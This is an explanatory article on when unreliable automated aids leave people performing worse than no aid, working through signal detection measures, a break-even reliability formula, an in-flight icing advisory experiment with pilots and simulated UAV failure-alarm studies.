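# When unreliable automated aids make people perform worse than no aid: the icing and UAV experiments and the search for a reliability threshold

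## What does it mean for an aid to be worse than no aid?

An automated aid that is right most of the time can still leave its user performing worse than someone who does the same task alone. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found this with pilots who received wrong advice about in-flight icing (*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*). Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) found it with pilots of simulated unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) whose failure alarms were unreliable (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*).

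In this literature, an aid is an automated system that detects, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision. A smoke alarm is one example. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives two others: software that helps an interviewer tell deceptive answers from honest ones, and a combat identification system that helps soldiers tell friend from foe. Such systems work from incomplete data and will sometimes be wrong, but they can still improve the decisions of people, who also make mistakes.

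Often the user can also inspect the raw data, meaning the gauges, images or physical cues that the aid uses. In principle, the user could then ignore the aid and do no worse than without it. But inspecting the data takes time, and designers tend to add aids where the user has a concurrent task, another job to do at the same time.

### The unaided baseline

To show that an aid does harm, an experimenter needs an unaided baseline, which is the performance of a group who do the task without the aid. Many studies make other comparisons. Comparing an imperfect aid with a perfect one measures how much the aid's errors reduce performance, but both groups may still do better than people working alone. Other studies compare aided performance with a statistical ideal. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether orange or blue dominated an image of random dots, with help from an aid that was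 right 93% of the time. Participants performed well below what the best possible combination of their own judgments and the aid's would give. People can lose much of an aid's benefit in this way and still do better than they would without it.

The experiment in Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, included a group with no aid, which is needed to judge whether an aid is worse than none. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when its needle left the safe range. One group did this alone. A second group had a spoken alert that was always right. For a third group, the alert sounded at all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect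 alerts were right on 48 of 80 trials, a reliability of 60%.

### Four outcomes, and two ways to score them

Those counts come from a simple scheme. A detector meets either a real event or a non-event, and it either sounds or stays silent, which gives four outcomes:

- a hit is an alarm with a real event;
- a miss is silence with a real event;
- a false alarm is an alarm without one;
- a correct rejection is silence without one.

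The designer chooses how much evidence should trigger the alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more events but also causes more false alarms.

Because of this trade, the hit rate alone is a poor measure of quality; an alarm that never stops sounding has a perfect one. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", corrects for it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real events that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events that do. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. d′ is the z of the hit rate minus the z of the false alarm rate. A lookout who reports 84% of real events and 16% of non-events has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A second lookout who reports 93% of events and 31% of non-events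 has a d′ of about 1.5 − (−0.5), which is also 2. The second lookout is more willing to report an event, but both are equally good at telling events from non-events. A d′ of 0 is chance performance, and 5 is close to perfect.

d′ can be calculated for people, for aids and for the two together. In the gauge experiment, the students who worked alone reached a d′ of 3.03. Those with the false-alarm-prone alert reached only 2.04, a statistically reliable loss. The miss-prone group scored 2.61, which did not differ reliably from the baseline. Each of the imperfect alerts had a d′ of about 1.4 on its own, with half an error counted where there were none. The students with the false-alarm-prone alert therefore did better than the alert alone but worse than the students without it. The direction of the loss is clear enough, but its size should not be generalized to other settings, because the groups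 had only about eight members each and few real alarms sound on four out of every five uneventful occasions.

A user who hears an alarm needs to know whether it is true, which d′ does not measure. The share of alarms that are true is the predictive value of an alarm, and Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, write it as hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. It depends on both the detector and how common the events are. The first column below shows counts from an example in Schuler (2024), *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, in which 40 of 100 cases are real events. The second column shows the same detector, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, when events are rarer.

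| | 40 events in 100 cases | 5 events in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 32 | 4 |
| Misses | 8 | 1 |
| False alarms | 24 | 38 |
| Correct rejections | 36 | 57 |
| Share of all cases in which the aid is right | 68% | 61% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 57% | 10% |
| Share of silences that are true | 82% | 98% |

The detector has a d′ of about 1.1 in both columns, but in the second its user gets about nine false alarms for every true one. In the laboratory, Manzey and colleagues also changed only how often faults occurred, producing five versions of one alarm system with predictive values from 10% to 90%.

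The table also shows why a single reliability figure means little. Schuler's detector is right in 68% of all cases, but in 57% of those where it sounds and 82% of those where it stays silent. The two imperfect alerts in the gauge experiment were both 60% reliable, but one gave 72 alarms, of which 40 were true, and the other gave eight, all of them true.

### Two claims about harm

The phrase "worse than no aid" can carry either of two meanings:

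- (a) On the cases where the aid is wrong, people do worse than they would have done unaided.
- (b) On average over all cases, people do worse than they would have done unaided.

An aid can make people do worse on the cases it gets wrong and still improve their results overall. Suppose that people working alone get 80 out of 100 cases right. They then receive an aid that is right in 90 cases and wrong in 10. When its advice is correct they succeed 90% of the time, which gives 81 successes, and when it is wrong they succeed 40% of the time, which gives 4. On the ten cases where the aid is wrong, they get 4 right instead of the 8 they would have got alone, but over all 100 cases they get 85 right instead of 80. Someone who studied only the aid's failures would wrongly conclude that people do better without it.

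Sarter and Schroeder's icing result supports claim (a) because accurate advice improved the pilots' handling of the ice, while inaccurate advice made it worse than the baseline. Whether such an aid does harm on average depends on how often it is wrong. The UAV result at busy moments and the loss in the gauge experiment are evidence for claim (b), because their scores combine the occasions when the alarm was right with those when it was wrong.

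Claim (b) is false for some imperfect aids. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, gave four groups a miss-prone alarm system with reliabilities from about 69% to 94%. All four did better at the monitoring task than a control group without alarms. But the group with the least reliable system used more attentional effort to achieve this, and its performance on a concurrent task showed a relative decline. So a statement about the average needs to specify the task as well as the cases, because an aid can improve performance on the task it supports while making performance on another task worse.

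Claim (a) is easy to misjudge because an aid's errors may cluster in cases that are hard for everybody, and low scores on those cases would then be partly due to difficulty. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), for example, used a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea in which the aid was less reliable on the harder problems. A fair test compares people who received wrong advice with unaided people on those same cases, not with the unaided average. Difficulty may also change how much weight people give the advice, though studies differ on the direction. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), participants categorising shapes were more likely to seek the aid's help when the task was hard, and it influenced them more. Pharmer and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with people following the aid less on the harder problems.

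### The break-even reliability

How often must an aid be right before claim (b) stops being true? Let p be the aid's reliability, A the user's accuracy when the aid is right, W the user's accuracy when it is wrong, and B the accuracy of unaided people. A share p of the cases comes with right advice and a share 1 − p with wrong advice, so average accuracy with the aid is pA + (1 − p)W. The aid helps on average if

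pA + (1 − p)W > B

Subtracting W from both sides gives p(A − W) > B − W. As long as people do better with right advice than with wrong, A − W is positive, and dividing by it gives the break-even reliability:

p* = (B − W) / (A − W)

With the invented numbers above, A is 90%, W is 40% and B is 80%, so p* = 40/50, or 80%. An aid that is right 90% of the time yields an average accuracy of 85%, as before. One that is right 70% of the time yields 63 + 12 = 75%, which is below the 80% its users would achieve alone. The threshold is 80% because wrong advice lowers accuracy by 40 points and right advice raises it by 10, so the aid must be right four times for each time it is wrong to match unaided performance.

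The break-even reliability, p*, depends on the task and the people as well as the aid. If unaided people managed only 60% on the same task, and A and W stayed the same, p* would fall to 20/50, or 40%. If unaided people did as well as people with correct advice, p* would be 100%, and any error would make the aid a net loss. If wrong advice does no damage, so that W equals B, an aid that is ever right improves performance on average. The figure of about 70% that Wickens and colleagues cite as the point below which an aid stops being useful is therefore best read as a summary of particular tasks and people.

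The formula works for any score that can be averaged case by case, such as response time (with the inequality reversed), but not for d′, which is calculated from two rates and has no value for a single case. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. When a missed engine failure does far more harm than a needless check, A, W and B have to be average harms or benefits, which can change p* a lot.

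### Why A and W do not stay fixed

Its main assumption is that A and W stay the same as reliability changes, which would let an experimenter measure both with one aid and calculate the effect of a better or worse one. But people adjust to the aid they have. Schuler pooled experiments in which people used an aid alongside a second task. The more often alarms were true, the more often people acted on them without checking the raw data, and the more often silence was correct, the more often they relied on that too. W may therefore be very low for a very good aid, because nobody is checking when it fails, and higher for a poor aid, whose users have learned to check.

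Distrust also lowers A. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people had no means of checking an alarm, and when half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left a considerable number unanswered, including some real ones. Access to the raw data greatly reduced this effect, but it helped less when the workload was heavier. In the gauge experiment, students with the perfect alert responded to true alarms in 0.41 seconds on average, and those with the false-alarm-prone alert took 1.69 seconds. Unaided students took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials, so the false-alarm-prone alert made students slower than no alert even when it was right. A calculation that took A from the perfect alert would not have predicted this.

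The two adjustments have opposite effects on average accuracy. If the invented aid's reliability falls to 75% and A and W stay fixed, average accuracy is 77.5%, below the unaided 80%. If users become more watchful, so that W rises to 60% while A falls only to 88%, the average is 81% and the aid still helps. If the same suspicion makes them reject more good advice, so that A falls to 80% with W still at 60%, the average is 75%.

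A designer also can't count on users to abandon an aid that has become worthless, which would bring both A and W back to B. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) suggest that people tend to combine at least some of a decision aid's advice with their own judgment, as they would in a team, and that in most cases they give the aid either too much weight or too little. A break-even point calculated from a single aid is therefore a guess about aids with other levels of reliability. To find the actual break-even point, researchers need to test several levels of reliability on the same task against the same unaided baseline.

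## What happened when pilots were given wrong icing advice?

Sarter and Schroeder tested their icing aid at only one level of reliability, 70%, but they measured how pilots performed with right advice, wrong advice and no advice, the three quantities in the break-even formula. Wrong advice about icing can be especially harmful because a pilot who acts on it can make a stall worse. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back of an aircraft, can both lead to a stall, but the two stalls call for opposite recoveries.

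### Two stalls with opposite recoveries

Tilting a wing up into the oncoming air increases its angle of attack and produces more lift, up to a maximum angle. Beyond that angle, the air separates from the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Ice lowers the maximum angle, so an iced wing stalls at a higher speed. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Understanding the Stall-recovery Procedure For Turboprop Airplanes In Icing Conditions* (2005), John Dow describes a 1991 incident in which ice raised a turboprop airliner's stall speed from about 110 knots to about 140. Pilots cannot know the new maximum angle at any given moment.

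To recover from a wing stall caused by ice, the pilot has to push the control column forward. This lowers the nose, reduces the angle of attack and trades height for speed. Many pilots had instead learned in simulators to add power and hold the nose where it was to avoid losing height. That does not always work in an iced turboprop, because its engines may not have enough spare thrust. Dow examined flight recorder data from three fatal accidents between 1987 and 1997, which killed 134 people, and found that the pilots had not pushed the column forward early in the upset. Researchers working for NASA later re-created one of these accidents, the 1994 crash near Roselawn, Indiana, in a simulator. Fewer than half of the 40 newly hired airline pilots who flew it unaided recovered, so a good aid could help considerably.

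A tailplane stall works differently. The tailplane normally pushes the tail down, which keeps the nose up. According to NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing*, ice limits how hard the tailplane can push and makes it stall at a smaller angle. When it stalls, air separates from its lower surface, and this separation can spread back to the elevator, the hinged panel the pilot uses to raise and lower the nose. Low pressure beneath the elevator may then force it down, moving the control column forward without the pilot's input and dropping the nose sharply.

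Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences* explains that the pilot has to pull the column back to recover from a tailplane stall, but push it forward to recover from a wing stall. Pushing in a tailplane stall would move the elevator further in the direction the airflow has already forced it. In a wing stall, the angle of attack is already too large, and pulling back would increase it.

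Pilots also need to use flaps, the panels they extend from the back of the wing for landing, differently in the two stalls. If an iced wing has stalled and pilots can't get the nose down, Dow advises them to extend the flaps one step. But extended flaps help cause a tailplane stall. Pilots can almost always avoid a tailplane stall by using less flap on the approach, according to Flight Ops Research's *Icing Aerodynamics*.

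Pilots may not have good evidence about which surface has the ice. They often can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, and ice on the wing can be a poor guide to ice on the tailplane. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a tailplane stall in which the wings had very little ice and the tailplane had half an inch. An autopilot makes the problem worse because it corrects for the effects of ice, which hides them from the pilot until the autopilot reaches its limits and disconnects.

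Few aircraft are prone to tailplane stalls. *Flying* says the risk is mainly in twin-engine turboprops and warns that widely used older training material has left many pilots confused about which recovery applies. Official advice has erred in the other direction. AVweb's *FAA Advice on Icing* criticised a US aviation regulator's bulletin that told pilots to treat any buffet, a shaking of the airframe, as a coming stall and to lower the angle of attack at once, which would be the wrong response to a tailplane stall. An aid that could tell the two kinds of icing apart would therefore give pilots information they often can't get from their eyes, training or manuals.

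### The Smart Icing System

The aid in the experiment simulated a system under development at the University of Illinois. The aeronautical engineer Michael Bragg began work on the system after the Roselawn crash, according to MIT Technology Review's *Icy Flight* (2001). The university began funding the icing research group in July 1997, according to FlightGear's *University of Illinois at Urbana Champain*. NASA later became the main sponsor.

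Most icing sensors detect ice but do not measure what it does to the aircraft. In Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, the team argued that the thickness of the ice is a poor guide to its effect, because the effect also depends on the ice's shape and on how fast it builds up on different parts. They proposed to use the whole aircraft as the sensor. A computer would compare the aircraft's speed, angle of attack, control positions and response to control movements with those expected of a clean aircraft. A neural network, a program that learns a relationship from examples, would turn the differences into an estimate of how severe the icing was. The full design had four functions:

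- detect the ice and estimate its effect on performance and control;
- switch on the de-icing equipment and keep the pilot informed;
- restrict the aircraft to manoeuvres that remain safe with the ice on it;
- adjust the flight controls to keep the aircraft manageable within those restrictions.

In simulations of steady, level flight, the network's estimates were very accurate: at only 0.31% of the moments sampled did the error exceed 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and one with a standard amount of ice. But Bragg and colleagues attributed much of this accuracy to a good model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available for a real aircraft. They also found that long atmospheric waves could reduce an aircraft's performance in a way that resembled icing. In flight tests on a Twin Otter, a small turboprop, turbulence appeared to distort the measurements.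 A working system might therefore have made errors, though nobody had established how many. The experimenters chose the 70% figure in the pilot experiment rather than measuring the system's accuracy.

Nadine Sarter's group, which handled the human side of the project, sent 6,407 questionnaires to pilots at nine regional airlines and analysed 386 replies. In these, 93% of respondents said they detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it. With so few replies the exact share means little, but the answer is consistent with the limits of the pilots' instruments. Pilots said that in their worst encounters, icing began suddenly and the aircraft then quickly lost performance.

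The group's proposed cockpit interface could present a diagnosis in two ways. A status display would show where the ice was, on the wing or on the tailplane, and leave the pilot to choose the response. A command display would recommend the response, saving the pilot the step from diagnosis to action. Bragg and colleagues expected both to carry a risk of automation bias, in which pilots accept the aid's output instead of checking the evidence themselves. They also mentioned the opposite danger, that pilots who distrust the aid ignore it when it is right.

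The project closed after its funding ran out in 2003, according to the University of Illinois Distributed Museum's *Smart Ice Management System*. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* reports a test of a later NASA system that warned pilots as they neared the limits of safe flight with ice. Twenty-nine pilots flew the same approaches with either the system or ordinary displays, and those who had the system had fewer dangerous upsets. That test measured the value of the aid as it worked in the simulator, whereas Sarter and Schroeder's experiment included deliberate errors.

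### The design of the experiment

Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. The baseline group had no aid, the second group had the status display and the third had the command display. Each pilot flew 20 approaches using the instrument landing system, in which radio beams guide an aircraft down to the runway. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in another eight, and not at all in the remaining four.

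The pilots flew in a simulator on a moving base, which reproduced physical signs of icing such as buffet of the airframe or the controls. The baseline pilots had only this raw data to go on, while the aided pilots also had the display. If the aided pilots did worse, they did so despite having more information.

From one approach to another, Sarter and Schroeder varied how familiar the type of icing was, when the ice began to form and whether the autopilot was on. They also gave each pilot in the aided groups both right and wrong information, so differences in skill between pilots can't explain any difference in performance with right and wrong advice. The comparison with the baseline is weaker because it is between different pilots, and nine pilots are few enough for one or two unusually good or bad ones to shift the result.

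If the 70% applied to all 20 approaches, 14 came with correct information and six with wrong information. Bragg and colleagues do not report which six were wrong, or what the experimenters told the pilots about reliability. Both details affect how far the result applies elsewhere. Pilots have more reason to check the advice if they know that nearly a third of it is wrong than if they have heard only that the aid is new and sophisticated. A pilot who gets the first wrong diagnosis on the second approach also has much longer to become wary than one who gets it on the fifteenth.

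### The effect of right and wrong advice

Bragg and colleagues report how often the pilots stalled:

| Condition | Share of approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.00% |
| Aid, right information | 18.08% |
| Aid, wrong information | 88.89% |

Correct information reduced the aided pilots' stall rate by about 12 percentage points, or two-fifths of the baseline rate. When the same pilots received wrong information, they stalled on nearly nine approaches in ten, almost three times the baseline rate and about 59 points above it.

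The table gives one figure for right information and one for wrong, although there were two kinds of display, status and command. The figures most likely pool the two groups, but Bragg and colleagues do not say so. They do say that pilots with either display performed better than the baseline when the information was right and worse than it when the information was wrong. Wrong information therefore worsened the performance even of pilots who received no explicit instruction.

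Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information harmed pilots' performance most when it came from the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues give no separate stall rates for these conditions, so the size of the two differences is unclear. The unfamiliar type was most likely ice on the tailplane, since pilots seldom meet it and, as AOPA notes, textbooks and aircraft handbooks don't normally cover its warning signs or recovery. If so, the aid's errors did the most harm when pilots most needed help.

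The number of approaches behind these percentages is uncertain. Nine baseline pilots with 16 icy approaches each make 144 approaches, but no whole number of stalls out of 144 gives the baseline rate of 30.00%. Forty-three stalls give 29.86% and 44 give 30.56%. Fifty-four stalls in all 180 baseline approaches would give exactly 30%, but that total includes the flights without ice. The rate for wrong information, the highest in the table, equals eight-ninths. That fits 96 stalls in 108 approaches, the number 18 pilots would fly with six wrong diagnoses each, but it also fits eight stalls in nine approaches.

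The wrong information may also have fallen on the harder approaches, in which case the comparison with 30% exaggerates its effect. But this could explain only part of the difference if the aid was wrong on six approaches in 20 and right information did no harm. Unaided pilots must then have stalled at least 18% of the time on the 14 approaches where the aid was right. Since their overall average was 30%, they can have stalled on at most 58% of the other six, whereas pilots with wrong information stalled on 89%. Even on this least favourable assumption, the wrong advice added about 31 points. Claim (a), that people do worse when the aid is wrong, therefore still holds, though the true effect could be much smaller than 59 points.

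### Did the aid do harm on average?

Bragg and colleagues give no average across right and wrong information. What follows is a calculation from their three figures, not a finding of the experiment. With right information on 70% of approaches and wrong information on 30%, the aided pilots' average stall rate is

0.70 × 18.08% + 0.30 × 88.89% = 12.7% + 26.7% ≈ 39%

The baseline without the aid is 30%, so on these numbers pilots did worse with the aid, both on average and when its advice was wrong.

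Stalls are bad, so the differences in the break-even formula change sign:

p* = (88.89 − 30.00) / (88.89 − 18.08) = 58.89 / 70.81 ≈ 83%

A wrong diagnosis raises the risk of a stall by about 59 percentage points and a right one lowers it by about 12, so the aid has to be right about five times for every time it is wrong to break even. An aid that was 80% reliable would still leave pilots slightly worse off than with no aid, with stalls on about 32% of approaches. A 90% reliable aid would result in stalls on about 25%, a modest improvement. These projections assume that pilots would check a better aid as carefully as they checked this one.

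The average result is less certain than the effect of a wrong diagnosis. The 39% average is only nine points above the 30% baseline, which comes from nine pilots. If one of them had stalled on every approach instead of 30% of them, the baseline would have risen by about eight points and the gap would have almost disappeared. The 71-point gap between right and wrong information is far too large for one pilot to have produced.

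The aid was "70% reliable" overall, but if the stall rates cover only the 16 icy approaches, the relevant figure is its reliability on those approaches, which depends on where its six errors fell. If all six fell on icy approaches, the aid was right on ten of 16, or 62.5%, and the average stall rate was about 45%. If three of the errors were false reports of ice on ice-free approaches, the aid was right on 13 of the 16 icy ones, and the average was about 31%, just above the baseline. The average falls below the baseline, to about 27%, only if the aid was wrong on all four ice-free approaches. The aid therefore probably made pilots perform worse on average, though the figures don't establish this for certain.

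Differences in difficulty between approaches would change the break-even reliability. They would not change the 39% and the 30%, as long as all the groups flew the same set of approaches, because each figure is an average over the whole set. If unaided pilots had stalled on 50% of the approaches where the aid was wrong and on about 21% of the others, wrong information would have added 39 points to the stall rate and right information would have removed only about three. The aid would then need to be right about 12 times for every error, a break-even reliability of about 92%. The figure of 83% is therefore a rough estimate for this simulator task and should not serve as a standard for icing aids in general.

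Stall frequency is also only one measure of how well a pilot handles ice. It counts a brief stall with height to spare the same as one close to the ground, and it doesn't measure workload or the rest of the approach.

### Status displays and command displays

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, unless designers can count on perfect reliability, status displays may be preferable to command displays in high-risk work such as space flight, medicine and process control. In their experiment the status display gave a more robust benefit and appeared less likely to cause automation bias, possibly because it leaves the pilot a step to complete. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tailplane still has to recall the recovery for a tailplane stall, and may then notice that the aircraft is not behaving as it would with tailplane ice. A pilot with a command display can act without thinking about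 where the ice is.

Yet pilots who used the status display also did worse than the baseline when it was wrong. In this task, ice could form in two places and each had one recovery, so a pilot who believed the status display had in effect received an instruction. The two kinds of display might differ more where a diagnosis leaves several reasonable responses open, as it often does in medicine, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

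Bragg and colleagues drew a more qualified conclusion from the same results. They argued that a command display may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of sometimes taking the wrong action. They preferred a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time to decide.

These two criteria conflict in the case the experiment studied. A stall on approach is urgent, which favours the command display, but the wrong recovery can be fatal because the aircraft has little height to lose, which favours the status display. To choose between them, a designer would need to know how much better the command display is when it is right and how much worse it is when it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it prevents five more stalls than a status display in every 100 approaches when the information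 is right, and causes 20 more in every 100 when the information is wrong. The command display would then lead to fewer stalls on average only if the aid were right more than 80% of the time, since four right commands are needed to make up for each wrong one. Bragg and colleagues report no such comparison and no response times, so their case for command displays rests on the reasonable assumption that skipping a step saves time.

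The urgency of a pilot's decision depends partly on how early the aid gives its information. Bragg and colleagues described a fictional accident in which a commuter aircraft suffers a tailplane stall on a steep approach, while its crew are busy with a change of runway and a failed hydraulic pump. Their proposed system would have warned the crew during the approach that ice was building up on the tail and the de-icing equipment there had failed. The crew could then have compared a status display with the aircraft's behaviour and changed the approach before any stall began. In the last seconds, automatic limits would have kept the aircraft out of the steep descent. Sarter and Schroeder's results apply to the period between the early warning and the automatic intervention, when the pilot still makes the decision but has little time to check the advice. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust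 Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, later studied whether a continuously updated indication of the aid's confidence would help pilots decide when to follow it.

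## What happened when the failure alarms of UAV pilots were unreliable?

Pilots of simulated UAVs who had unreliable failure alarms missed more failures than pilots who had no alarms, but only while they were busy with something else. When they had attention to spare, even a poor alarm helped. The harm is more surprising than in the icing experiment, where pilots acted on wrong advice and made a stall worse, because a pilot who doubts a failure alarm can check a gauge and carry on.

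### The simulator and its three tasks

In 2002 the US Army wanted to fly more of its Hunter and Shadow UAVs but was short of pilots, partly because each vehicle needed two. One flew the aircraft and watched its systems, and the other worked the camera and searched for targets. The Army hoped one person could do both jobs, eventually for two or more vehicles at once. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) tested how much one person could manage, using a simulator at the University of Illinois with tasks based on the work of Hunter and Shadow pilots.

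The pilot sat at one screen with four windows, which held a camera view of the ground, a map, a message box and four gauges. With a joystick and a keypad, the pilot did three tasks at the same time:

- Fly to a series of command targets and report on them. The message box gave the coordinates and a question, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On arrival, the pilot circled the target and moved and zoomed the camera to find the answer.
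- Search the ground along the route for hidden targets, which were small and camouflaged.
- Watch the gauges for system failures. Each gauge had a white bar that drifted slowly up and down. When a bar entered a red zone, that system had failed and the pilot had to report it.

The gauges were easy to read, unlike the deliberately awkward one that Dixon and colleagues used in their later experiment with students. But it was hard to check them often enough, because pilots had to look away from the camera view.

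When eighteen licensed pilots flew the first missions, the three tasks interfered considerably with one another. Presenting some of the information by sound instead of on the screen relieved only part of the interference. Wickens and Dixon suggested that the mental effort of handling the camera image outweighed the benefit of freeing the eyes. They related this to "cognitive tunneling", in which a person under heavy workload concentrates on one task and neglects the others for too long.

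### What reliable alerts achieved

Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, had 24 pilots fly either one UAV or two at once. They flew without help, with some information presented by sound, and with automatic control of the flight path. Adding a second UAV worsened performance on all three tasks. Both kinds of help improved performance and reduced that loss. Hearing about system failures was especially useful because it let pilots do much more at the same time. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) also found that perfectly reliable alerts helped, in a study of 36 licensed pilots.

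These experiments show how much an audible alarm can help at its best. Watching gauges is a low priority for most pilots, and failures are so rare that most checks find nothing wrong. If the alarm is always right, the pilot can ignore the gauges until it sounds.

### Two ways of depending on an alarm

A pilot who uses an alarm in this way is trusting it to be right both when it sounds and when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls these two kinds of dependence compliance, which is acting promptly when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is leaving the monitored display unchecked while the alarm is silent. He had already suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which people did not make the best use of a warning system.

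The distinction leads to different predictions for the two kinds of error. If an alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong, its user learns that any given alarm may be false, and so finishes what they are doing before they look, or ignores some alarms altogether. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, making users respond more slowly and miss more failures in the task that the alarm supports. Users can still leave the gauges unchecked while the alarm is silent, because silence remains a good sign that nothing is wrong.

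An alarm that often misses failures should reduce reliance but leave compliance high. Pilots still have good reason to respond at once when it sounds, but they can't take silence to mean that the systems are working, so they have to keep checking the gauges. This should take attention away from their other tasks. In the simulator, pilots with a miss-prone alarm should find fewer hidden targets.

Neither prediction by itself implies that an unreliable alarm is worse than none, because a pilot who distrusted it could still watch the gauges as an unaided pilot does.

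### The first experiments with unreliable alerts

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested the predictions in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. They varied how reliable the alerts were overall and whether their errors were mainly false alarms or misses. They measured how well participants completed the mission, found hidden targets and dealt with system failures.

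False alarms from the less reliable aids were associated with poorer performance on system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Dixon and Wickens concluded that an aid must be fairly reliable to benefit all of a pilot's tasks.

These experiments measured performance rather than attention, so the explanation based on attention was an inference. A pilot who is slow to report a failure after an alarm may have looked at the gauges late, or may have looked immediately and then spent a long time checking, and performance scores alone can't show which happened. Participants also had few errors to learn from. According to Dixon and colleagues, an aid in the early UAV studies typically made only two or three errors of its more common kind. They add that the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to show whether false alarms reduce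 reliance as well as compliance.

### The eye-tracking study

Wickens and colleagues repeated part of this work with an eye tracker, which records where a person is looking. Their paper appeared in 2005, a year before the article on the original experiments. Thirty-nine volunteer student pilots each flew one practice leg and nine scored legs. Each pilot had either no alarm, an alarm that was always right, one prone to false alarms or one prone to misses.

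Each pilot faced ten system failures, with at most two in one leg. Real pilots would seldom see so many, but Army specialists had told the researchers that fairly frequent failures were plausible for these UAVs. Each failure lasted 30 seconds, and if the pilot had not reported it by then, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded. A pilot who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds could therefore have caught every failure without any aid.

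Some failures happened at quiet moments, when the pilot was only flying between targets, and others at busy moments, when the pilot was using the camera to inspect a target.

The researchers told pilots whether their alarm was perfectly reliable. They told those with an imperfect alarm which kind of error would be more common, but not how often the alarm would err. These pilots therefore had reason to adjust from the start, and any harm the alarms did cannot have come from a belief that the alarms were infallible.

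### How the alarms came to be "60% reliable"

Wickens and colleagues describe both imperfect alarms as 60% reliable, a figure they reached by comparing each alarm's four errors with the ten failures. The counts below follow from their description, and the percentages from those counts.

| | False-alarm-prone alarm | Miss-prone alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 7 |
| Misses | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 3 | 1 |
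| Share of failures that set off the alarm | 90% | 70% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 75% | 88% |

No natural way of counting cases makes either alarm right 60% of the time. The misses were among the ten failures, but the false alarms happened when nothing had failed, so they add to the number of cases. The false-alarm-prone alarm was right on nine of the 13 occasions when it sounded or should have sounded (69%), and the miss-prone alarm was right on seven of 11 (64%).

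Even those figures leave out correct rejections, which are hard to count because a continuous flight has no separate trials. In the simulator's first missions, ten legs took 50 to 70 minutes. If nine legs lasted about an hour and each half-minute counted as one case, an alarm with four errors would have been right in 116 of 120 cases, or about 97%.

The 60% label meant something different in the gauge experiment with students, where only 56% of the false-alarm-prone alert's alarms were true, compared with 75% for the same type of alert in the UAV experiment. Any threshold that combines such figures, including the one near 70%, mixes reliabilities that were counted differently.

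### What the pilots detected

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone alarm | Miss-prone alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, quiet moments | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, quiet moments | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, busy moments | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, busy moments | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Hidden targets detected, quiet moments | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
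| Time to detect a hidden target, quiet moments | 6.1 s | 6.5 s | 7.6 s | 10.1 s |

At quiet moments, every group detected every failure, and all three alarms sped up the response. Even the miss-prone alarm cut the average response time from 7.2 seconds to 3.4. At busy moments, the perfect alarm still helped, but pilots with either imperfect alarm did worse than pilots with no alarm. Those with the false-alarm-prone alarm detected fewer than half as many failures as unaided pilots and took about twice as long to respond.

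Those pilots must have failed to act on many true alarms. Suppose that five of the ten failures came at busy moments. The alarm missed only one failure in the whole session, so it must have sounded for at least four of those five, or 80%. Pilots reported only 42% of the failures at busy moments, so at least 38% set off the alarm and still went unreported. A pilot who reported a failure at every alarm, without looking at a gauge, would have caught far more of them but would also have made three false reports.

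The same comparison is not possible for the miss-prone alarm, because Wickens and colleagues do not report how many of its three misses occurred at busy moments. If all three did, the alarm caught only 40% of the five busy-moment failures, and the pilots did better by catching 58%. If none did, the alarm caught all five, and the pilots ignored many true alarms.

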